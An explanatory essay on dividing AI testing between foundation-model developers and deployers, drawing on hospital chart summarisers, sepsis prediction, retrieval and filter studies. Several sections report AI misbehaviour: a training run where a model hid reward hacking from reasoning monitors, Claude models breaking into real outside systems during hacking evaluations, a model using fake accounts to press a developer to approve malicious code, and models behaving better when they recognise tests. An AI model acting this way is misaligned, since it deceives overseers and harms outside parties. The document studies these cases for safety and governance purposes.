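# Who should test a foundation model: the upstream developer or each downstream deployer

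## The AI supply chain and the two ways to organise testing

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 4, is an AI model that is trained on broad data, and other firms can use it to build many different products. EU law calls this a general-purpose AI model. A few companies train the leading models, and thousands of others write software around them for banks, schools, law firms and hospitals. Somebody has to test whether the resulting products work and whether they do harm. This could be the company that trained the model, each organisation that puts a product into use, or an outsider who did neither.

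The upstream developer is the company that trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer is an organisation that puts an application built on the model into use. Some firms, called downstream developers, also change the model itself, usually by training it further on their own data. The work behind a single product, and the knowledge needed to test it, can be spread among them.

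### From training to the patient's chart

In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried out a tool that summarises patients' charts, so that the hospital could check it before clinical use. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports what the physicians thought of it. The tool runs inside the hospital's electronic health record software, which is made by Epic Systems. A physician picks notes from a list and gets back a short summary.

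The chain starts with OpenAI, which trained GPT-4 and released the version in question in March 2023. The developer decides what data goes into training, what the model learns to refuse and when it is ready for sale. Firms further down the chain work from whatever the developer chooses to disclose, which may be little. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scored Meta's openness about Llama 4, gave the company zero on the question of which public datasets it had used most.

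The model then runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and the host's data rules determine whether the developer can see what customers do with it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or the model's answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a setting under which it stores no customer data and shares none, but customers who want certain models must accept another setting that allows sharing with the developer. Under terms like Microsoft's, a model could produce a million chart summaries without its developer seeing any of them.

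Epic turned a general text model into a chart summariser. The tool sent GPT-4 a fixed prompt (the written instruction included with every request), which was the same at every site. It drew on three kinds of clinical note and could handle at most 8,192 tokens of input and output together, a token being a word or a piece of one. San Diego could not change the prompt or the model, which was almost a year and a half old by the time of the trial. Epic also decided what feedback it would collect. It required ratings in a fixed format, and 133 of 208 summaries were rated positively. The hospital also asked its physicians for comments in their own words, and Kahl and colleagues found criticisms there that the ratings had missed, including some about summaries the same physicians had marked as good.

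Other hospitals do more of the building themselves, so the same steps in the supply chain can fall to different organisations. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NYU Langone spent six weeks writing and revising its own prompt for an Epic tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) covers the installation of Qwen3-235B, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, on a Brussels hospital's own machines, which made the hospital both host and integrator. Duke's health system develops and operates its own record-search assistant, described in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026).

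The physician and the patient are at the end of the chain. The physician can compare the summary with the chart, must do so under the arrangement Kahl and colleagues describe, and is liable for acting on a mistake. The patient has no part in producing the summary but bears the consequences. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft helped fund, describes the general problem that developers know their models' weaknesses and users know how the models are used, but nobody knows both.

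"Deployer" has more than one meaning. San Diego is a deployer, and so, loosely, is Epic, which offers the finished tool to hospitals. The EU's AI Act calls the firm that builds an application its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Academic authors often use "deployer" for the firm that builds the application.

### Model tests and application tests

An application is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and users. Faults can enter at any of these points, and their source isn't always obvious. In the written comments on 147 San Diego summaries, the reviewers coded 46 complaints about missing information, 27 about technical limits such as the token cap, 20 about confusing content and five about false statements. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, though a note the tool had read mentioned it.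 Another described a patient's narrowed heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had written severe.

The heart-valve error looks like a fault in the model, and the token cap is part of the tool. The omissions are harder to attribute. Kahl and colleagues blame them partly on the use of a single prompt, since an emergency physician and a family doctor want different things from the same chart. At NYU Langone, a fault came from combining the model and the tool. The models then available could not process a whole hospital stay, so the tool gave them summaries of summaries, and the drafts often put events in the wrong order.

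A model test examines the foundation model alone, before anyone builds it into a product. Meta's testing of Llama 4 is a typical example. Meta ran the model through standard sets of questions in reasoning, coding and image understanding. It also hired experts to attack the model with hostile prompts, known as red teaming, and checked whether it would help someone plan an attack with chemical or biological weapons. Meta reported all its results for the model in a 16-bit number format but also released compressed versions that need less hardware, so a deployer may be running something slightly different from what Meta tested.

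An application test examines the complete product on the tasks, data and people it will meet. San Diego's trial was one, using real charts and the physicians who would read the summaries. Such a test also measures what people do with the product's output. At NYU Langone, residents who had three minutes for each text changed 31.5% of the AI drafts and 44.8% of the physician-written drafts. Senior physicians then judged the edited texts without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and rated the AI ones slightly worse for invented or erroneous statements. The hurried residents had missed some errors, which testing GPT-4 alone could not have measured.

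Some tests fall between testing the model alone and testing a deployed product. Meta also tested Llama together with Llama Guard, a filter that screens prompts and answers, in common set-ups such as a chatbot. These set-ups resemble a product more than the model alone does, but they are still very different from use in a cardiology ward. For *Under the radar* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. It concluded that laboratory tests of models are valuable but need to be paired with tests in context.

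Who runs a test is separate from what the test examines. The maker can test its own product, as Meta did, or the customer can test it before use, as San Diego did. A third party, such as a government institute or a specialist firm, can also run the test, but then someone has to decide who hires and pays it. Epic is hard to place because it is both OpenAI's customer, directly or through a host, and the hospital's supplier. Kahl and colleagues expect other hospitals to get similar results from the tool because the prompt is the same everywhere. If they are right, "the deployer should test it" could describe two very different policies, one thorough test by Epic or several hundred by hospitals.

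### Two pure arrangements

In upstream testing, the developer tests the model once and every deployer relies on the result. In downstream testing, each deployer tests its own application and the developer has no obligation to test. Hardly anyone defends either in its pure form, but most proposals lean one way or the other. The reasons for leaning either way are easier to judge if we consider the pure forms, without the compromises.

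The case for upstream testing rests on the number of products that depend on each model, access to the model, and resources. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) places a small, concentrated group of model producers at the core of a supply chain that runs across many industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a fault in one of their models can surface in hundreds of products. A single test at the source could catch it for all of them. Access matters because testers can find some dangers only if they can examine and modify the model itself. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, as saying that a search for dangerous capabilities has to include red teaming by testers who can retrain the model, and that testing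 only the intended use is insufficient.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that model providers have more technical expertise and money than the firms they supply, and Reed and colleagues add that deployers are often small. Ten San Diego physicians who could tell a good chart summary from a bad one could not have said whether GPT-4 would help someone make a pathogen, and they had no reason to check. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that well-meaning users may also cause harm in high-risk settings because they know too little about the model, but this is at least as good a reason to require developers to pass on information as to require them to test.

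*Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) makes the best-known legal case for the other side. Hacker, Engel and Mauer objected to a draft of the EU's AI Act that required risk management for every high-risk use of a system. Because a foundation model has an open-ended list of possible uses, many of them high-risk, its developer would have to foresee and reduce every danger to health, safety and rights in every setting. They thought this was unrealistic and mostly unnecessary, since many of the uses would never happen. They would put the duties on whoever applies the model to a particular high-risk use, such as scoring job applicants.

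Hacker and colleagues would leave more duties with developers than summaries of their position suggest. Developers would still have to follow rules against discrimination, because bias is best dealt with in the training data, and to disclose information. Hacker and colleagues also concede that deployers cannot comply alone, and propose a procedure modelled on pre-trial discovery in American courts for getting information from developers without revealing trade secrets. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a blunter version of the argument when it told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on operators rather than developers, since operators make the decisions that matter most to society.

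Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with few exceptions, a question about safety has no answer until someone specifies the context. For example, a phishing email can be identical to an ordinary email, because what makes it malicious is the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails. The essay is mainly about misuse, although people often cite it, understandably, in favour of testing applications. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. They think studying the model makes sense when the concern is people relying too heavily on flawed medical or legal advice, and a hospital summariser is closer to that case than to phishing. They also want third parties to lead red teaming, and do not ask deployers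 to do the testing. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safeguards do belong in the model.

Upstream developers themselves make part of the case for downstream testing. In the Llama 4 model card, which describes the model to those who build on it, Meta tells "developers", meaning downstream firms, to carry out "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before they deploy anything. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* includes the text, and ConductAtlas's *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing* recorded the same sentence in Meta's card in July 2026. Meta explains that its own testing could not cover every scenario. For example, it tested image understanding with up to five images at a time, and it says anyone who wants to use more should do further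 tests.

The reason is sound but incomplete, and the recommendation also suits Meta, which doesn't have to pay for the tests. But Meta does not disclaim testing altogether. It has elsewhere said that some protections work only when the model's provider applies them and others only inside a specific application. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) likewise expects that in many cases the provider will check the model and the firm offering the application will check the application. After hearing from both camps, NTIA wanted developers and deployers both to be accountable and to share information with each other. How far the law now requires this is a separate question, and agreeing that both should test doesn't settle which tests each should run.

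### Four criteria

Any division of the testing work can do well or badly in four respects. One is detection, or which faults a test can find. Checking whether a model helps with weapons takes different testers, data and kinds of access from checking whether it leaves out transplant assessments, and a test that is excellent for one may be useless for the other.

Testing by each deployer also takes a lot of staff time. For a single summarising tool, NYU Langone, a large academic hospital, used eight physicians to write a quality standard, a team to work on the prompt, ten residents to edit drafts and eight senior physicians to rate them. It chose 100 admissions because that was what its resources allowed. A small clinic buying the same software probably couldn't manage this.

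Deployers that run their own tests may also repeat one another's work. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a Dutch academic hospital's own comparison in April 2025, in which eight clinicians graded 292 pairs of summaries. Whether such a test duplicates earlier ones depends on how much the tools, records and readers differ. Another hospital with Epic's standard prompt might learn little by repeating San Diego's trial, but NYU Langone had written a prompt that nobody else had tested.

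The last criterion is conflict of interest, or who gains or loses by the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have good reason to look for flaws they can fix, because fixing them avoids bad press. Developers have much less reason to look for dangerous uses they cannot prevent, since finding one would mean admitting that they had released the model anyway. Deployers have conflicts too. A hospital that has put months into a tool would like it to pass, and people affiliated with Epic, the supplier, helped write the NYU Langone study. Outsiders can also have conflicts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons had come from groups with the same few funders.

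## What only the upstream developer can test

Developers have their best claim to the testing work where a test needs something that they alone possess.

### What the developer holds

Test questions often circulate on the internet, and a model trained on them may score well from memory. A deployer can suspect this from odd results, but the developer can check by searching the training data. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models includes a section on contamination of its evaluation data.

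The developer also has the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A tester with the weights can retrain the model or examine its internal workings while it answers. Developers keep checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. They can compare checkpoints to work out when a behaviour appeared and what they had changed just before.

Customers usually get the model with its protections switched on. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company filters input and adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy to requests sent through its API (the interface for customers' software). A customer who asks for help with an attack and gets a refusal has therefore tested the model, the reminder and the filter together. The refusal doesn't show what would happen if someone got round the filter.

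Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The developer can keep and search all of it, while several companies show customers only a summary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during hacking evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which Anthropic found while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran a larger search that no customer could have run. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan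 flagged. It found no other case as severe.

A developer can share its access with outside evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Anthropic later gave METR extensive unpublished data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic used its contractual right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A deployer who relies on those conclusions has to trust METR's judgement, because the published version omits most of the best evidence.

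### A dangerous-capability evaluation, step by step

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm or cause it on its own. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains such evaluations for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model.

Testers start by identifying who might cause what harm, and which part of the work the model could take over. For hacking, the threat might be a criminal group with some skill but too few experts to attack many companies at once. This step doesn't require access to the model, and a bank may know its own attackers better than Google does.

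The testers then choose tasks that represent the hard parts of the threat, such as finding a weakness in a practice network. A customer with ordinary access could run some of these tasks, until the filters or the developer's terms of use prevented it.

The next task is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance the model is capable of. A failure shows only that the model failed under the conditions of the test, so testers give it tools, more time and repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task one time in 20, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%. A customer with enough money can also repeat attempts, but it can't remove the safeguards, a step Anthropic describes as standard for hacking evaluations. It also usually can't retrain the model to stop refusing, although a thief who had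 stolen the weights could.

Even developers are not always sure that their tests have drawn out a model's full abilities. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 pilot report that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage abilities. If a developer with full access has this doubt, a customer's failure to get dangerous help from a model is very weak evidence that the model can't give it.

The testers compare the results with a threshold, preferably one the developer set beforehand. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In principle, anyone can compare a published score with a published threshold, but interpreting the evidence often takes more judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models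 Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The last step is the release decision. In May 2025, after its pre-release tests, Anthropic decided to release Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections and Claude Sonnet 4 under the less demanding Level 2. A customer can only decline to buy a model, which leaves it on sale to everyone else. Ordinary customers also get access too late to inform the release decision. xAI, for example, ran its evaluations on a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast before release.

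### A finding from inside a training run

In 2026, Google discovered a training error that no customer could have found. It occurred during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Models sometimes learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model may write code that passes the automatic checks but is otherwise useless. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty either by reward hacking less or by no longer mentioning it.

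*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone monitoring the reasoning for them. But features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2).

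Google also examined a comparable run after hiding the reasoning from the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the other run.

To make this finding, Google needed to see the full reasoning, compare the model's behaviour at the beginning and end of training, compare it with a second run, and know that the penalty had reached the reasoning at all. A customer who received the finished model would have seen little talk of shortcuts and might have taken that as a good sign. University researchers could perhaps produce the same effect in their own model, but they couldn't tell whether it had happened at Google.

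The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon hides a shortcut. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has had similar accidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviews the disclosures in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which include grading pressure on written reasoning and, in a production run, direct training on misaligned behaviour. Outsiders know about these events because the developers disclosed them.

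### Harms that add up across deployers

Some faults are too rare for any one deployer to notice. Suppose a chart summariser leaves out a life-threatening allergy once in 10,000 summaries. A hospital that checks 200 summaries, about as many as the San Diego physicians rated, has a 2% chance of finding the fault. If 500 hospitals each used it to produce 100,000 summaries a year, it would leave out 5,000 allergies a year. A developer or a supplier such as Epic that checked 50,000 summaries would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one case, if its test charts resembled the hospitals' own.

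Other harms arise because many products make the same mistake. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to look for correlated bias and for failures that could affect several high-stakes uses at once. Suppose ten employers each screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If the errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten products use the same model and it makes the same errors every time, the chance is one in ten.

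Each employer's own test would show a 10% error rate in both cases. The difference appears only when someone compares the employers' results or tests the model they share. Real products would fall between the two extremes because their prompts and data differ, and a test of the model alone can't show how far those differences break the pattern.

The developer is well placed to test the shared model, but under cloud terms like Microsoft's it doesn't have the deployers' records. It could find that the model tends to make a certain error, but not learn how many people the error had affected. Somebody would have to collect results from the deployers to find that out.

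### Weights that nobody can recall

Testing before release is especially important if the developer intends to publish the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can add a filter or withdraw the model after release. Once a developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4, it no longer controls every copy. If it later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone replace the copy they have.

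Users of published weights can also remove the protections by leaving out a companion filter such as Llama Guard or by retraining the model until it stops refusing. The developer therefore needs to know before publication what the model could do once modified. Testing whether the original model refuses requests provides little evidence of this.

Publishing a model lets outsiders run some of the tests that only the developer could run before. Anyone with enough hardware can retrain Llama 4 or examine its internal workings, and may find faults that Meta missed. But these testers still lack the training data and the checkpoints, and any dangerous ability they find is already available to everyone else. Barrett and colleagues recommend practices including staged release, which widens access gradually, and structured access, which keeps the model behind a controlled interface. Either could let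 outsiders test a model while the developer can still decide not to publish it.

### A rule based on access

Barrett and colleagues also propose a general rule for dividing the work. An organisation should take on a risk assessment or risk management task if it has the information or capability to do something constructive about it, or the opportunity to develop that capability. It should also take on the task if it has substantially greater access or capability than others in the supply chain.

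Under the rule, the developer is responsible for the weapons tests and the search through training records. The hospital or Epic is responsible for checking for missing transplant assessments, because they know what a summary is for and can change the product or how people use it. The rule's wording about developing a capability means that a rich developer can't drop a test by never hiring anyone who could run it.

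However, the rule can give the same task to several organisations, such as Epic and each of its hospitals, and it does not settle whether one test would be enough for all of them. When nobody has everything a task requires, as with errors spread across many deployers, the comparison with others in the chain still identifies whoever has the most of what is needed. But the profile is voluntary guidance, and a developer that does not want to run a test can argue that someone else is better placed to do it.

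### Limits of the developer's view

Even with privileged access to its model, a developer doesn't know what thousands of customers will do with it. Barrett and colleagues want developers to list potential uses and misuses from the planning stage onwards, and to keep adding what downstream firms discover and what they themselves learn from monitoring their APIs for abuse. A developer that publishes its model's weights may have no API traffic to monitor. Many failures also depend on a deployer's particular records and on who reads the output, so even a long list of uses would not reveal them.

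The evidence can also fall short on questions the developer is best placed to answer. One is whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, relying partly on knowledge that customers don't have. For example, it judged it "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training processes it used had produced severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to the company.

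In October, METR published an assessment of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

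The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers' reasoning is less reassuring than their conclusion because it relies on limited capability, which will no longer hold as models improve.

Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that this may be more common than it believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved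 training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. If they knew, a deployer can infer little from the good results about how those models will behave in its own product.

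## What only shows up in the deployed application

A model can behave exactly as its developer reported and still fail in a product, where the users, instructions, documents and tools differ from those in the developer's tests. Mistakes can also have much more serious consequences in a product than on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Researchers have measured the effects of several of these differences, sometimes by running the same model with and without a single change.

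### Users who leave things out

Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and his colleagues ran a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers, released as a preprint in 2025 and later published in *Nature Medicine*. Nearly 1,300 people took part (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Doctors wrote the scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly out of breath. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

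AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that used other sources, such as internet searches. People with a chatbot identified the medical condition about a third of the time and chose the right course of action about 45% of the time. The control group did just as well. Yet chatbots score extremely highly on medical exams and benchmarks.

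The researchers blamed the gap on communication. Users often didn't know what information to give the model, and small changes in how they worded a question produced very different answers. The answers also mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell them apart. Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients, but AFP notes that the real users, unlike simulated ones, often left out relevant facts.

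The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and someone actually in pain might describe it better or worse. The models were also old by the time the journal published the trial, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Even so, exam scores don't measure how much a chatbot helps the public, because an exam question already contains the relevant facts.

Bean's colleague Adam Mahdi wants AI systems to go through something like a clinical trial, with diverse, real users. OpenAI could run one for ChatGPT because it both trains the model and offers the chatbot. A hospital tool built on the same model should be tested with the hospital's own staff. The NYU Langone residents who missed errors in AI drafts made different mistakes from the Oxford volunteers.

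### Documents that change the answers

Many applications search a collection of documents and give the model the most relevant passages along with the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model invents fewer facts this way, and one might expect trustworthy documents to make it safer too.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieved documents. Each model answered first from its own knowledge and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe. Adding documents markedly changed the behavior of eight of the 11 models, with large increases in unsafe answers. The smaller Llama 3 model's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and they spread from seven of 16 risk categories to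 all 16.

Retrieval can make a model less safe even when the Wikipedia documents it retrieves are safe. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and the smaller Llama 3 still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when its documents were safe. For GPT-4o the rate rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Some models used harmless text harmfully, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others added material from their own knowledge that they would not have given without the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources differs too much from the examples in a model's safety training.

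One model, Gemma 7B, seemed unaffected by the documents and gave few unsafe answers, partly because it was bad at using documents at all. On a separate set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it refused 22.2% of the time and answered only 42.5% correctly.

A follow-up confirms only part of the result. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five fairly small models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain it, and with unrelated documents. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the document contained the answer. Compared with having no documents, having on-topic documents without the answer left three models about as safe or safer, Microsoft's Phi slightly less safe, and Alibaba's Qwen clearly less safe. All five models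 were safest with unrelated documents, which counts against the idea that any long input weakens a model's safeguards.

The two studies used different models and questions and defined a safe document differently. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two judging models both labeled it unsafe, so some of their "safe" documents may have helped with the harmful request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose documents that didn't contain the answer. The effect of harmless documents is therefore probably real but limited to some models, and a deployer can't assume that its own model is unaffected.

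A safety ranking from model tests is still useful. Phi was the safest of the five models both with and without documents. But Qwen ranked third without documents and last with relevant ones, so a deployer who used the developers' scores to choose between Qwen and a lower-ranked model could have picked the one that was less safe in its application.

Developers could run much of this test themselves by attaching Wikipedia to their own models, and they are better placed to do so than academics. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service, and they asked researchers with internal access to run the benchmark. But developers can't attach a bank's internal memos or a hospital's patient notes.

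Testing a model without documents can also overstate how vulnerable the application is. An and colleagues used automated methods to find prompts that got past the safeguards of the smaller Llama 3 when it had no documents. Most of those prompts stopped working once the researchers added documents. Testers therefore have to attack the finished application to learn how easily an attacker could break it.

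### Instructions and specialist content

A deployer's standing instructions can also affect safety. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which small changes to these instructions, or to their length, made models less safe. The team, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, also ran the same safety tests on two of the agency's chatbots with different configurations and got notably different responses. But instructions don't always make a difference. When An and colleagues told models to use only the documents, the models gave unsafe answers about as often as when they could also use their own knowledge.

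Filters give a clearer measurement, because many are language models with written instructions about what to flag. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four general-purpose filters on the financial applications that concerned their employer, Bloomberg. People with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance attacked several question-answering systems at four events. At least three trained annotators then labelled most of the resulting 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. They marked 5,898 inputs and 772 outputs as unsafe under a list of risks that included market abuse, leaks of confidential information and improper investment advice.

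Each filter ran first with its normal instructions and then with instructions that described the financial risks as well. Gehrmann and colleagues also ran 649 ordinary business questions through the filters to see how often they blocked legitimate work.

| Filter | Unsafe inputs caught, normal instructions | Unsafe inputs caught, financial risks added | Ordinary questions blocked, normal instructions | Ordinary questions blocked, financial risks added |
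|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0% | 32.8% |

With normal instructions, the filters caught even fewer of the unsafe outputs, between 1% and 12%. The new instructions helped ShieldGemma most, but it then blocked almost a third of the ordinary questions, which would make it useless to a broker.

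Filters built for the general public predictably miss insider trading. More worryingly, they also do poorly on content they were built to catch, such as violence, hate and criminal planning. Llama Guard 3's developers reported an F1 score of 0.94 on their own test data, but on the financial data it scored 0.34 for this kind of content. F1 combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. The people writing the financial inputs were trying to cause trouble, and differences in definition explain some of the drop, but Gehrmann and colleagues don't think definitions explain most of it.

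Differing definitions of an acceptable answer are one reason to test the application. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, treats specialised advice as acceptable if the model adds a disclaimer. A firm whose regulator requires investment recommendations to suit the individual client may be unable to accept the same answer. A developer could not mark its model's answers correctly without knowing each customer's obligations.

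### Tools that take actions

Errors have greater consequences when an application can act. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of invented facts. A general-purpose model might make up a historical event, while a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy. An agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, might process the wrong refund or say it had paid one when it had not.

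Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) recommends that testers reproduce the application's real connections to its tools, including its memory of earlier sessions. They should also plan for tools that return garbled data or stop responding. The test must stay isolated from live systems, a precaution that failed in Anthropic's hacking evaluations. Testers should then check the agent's report against the actual results, for instance by opening a file the report lists as updated.

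Although this practical guidance doesn't include failure rates, the reason to involve the deployer is clear. A developer can test its model on a practice refund system, but only the shop knows how its own system handles a half-completed request, or above what amount a refund should require a manager's approval.

### Local patients and false alarms

The best data on how performance varies from place to place come from an older kind of AI. In 2018 Epic, which also made the San Diego chart summariser, released a model that estimated patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that weights a patient's measurements and adds them up. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

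*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65, and it notes that Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model in the 2021 study caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

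The gap came from the definition of sepsis as well as from different patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little use to clinicians. An honestly reported result could therefore still mislead a hospital that wanted to know something else.

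In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all done so. The new version outperformed the old one at all four. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

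Epic's average was now about right, but hospitals still needed local figures to use the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed to alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The model performed worse at sites that treated only complex referrals. Those sites also had more sepsis, and it tended to begin later in the stay.

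The right setting also depends on how disruptive false alarms are. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. A hospital with a dedicated sepsis nurse may find that acceptable, while a ward where staff already ignore half the alarms probably won't. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to validate it locally, and note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so.

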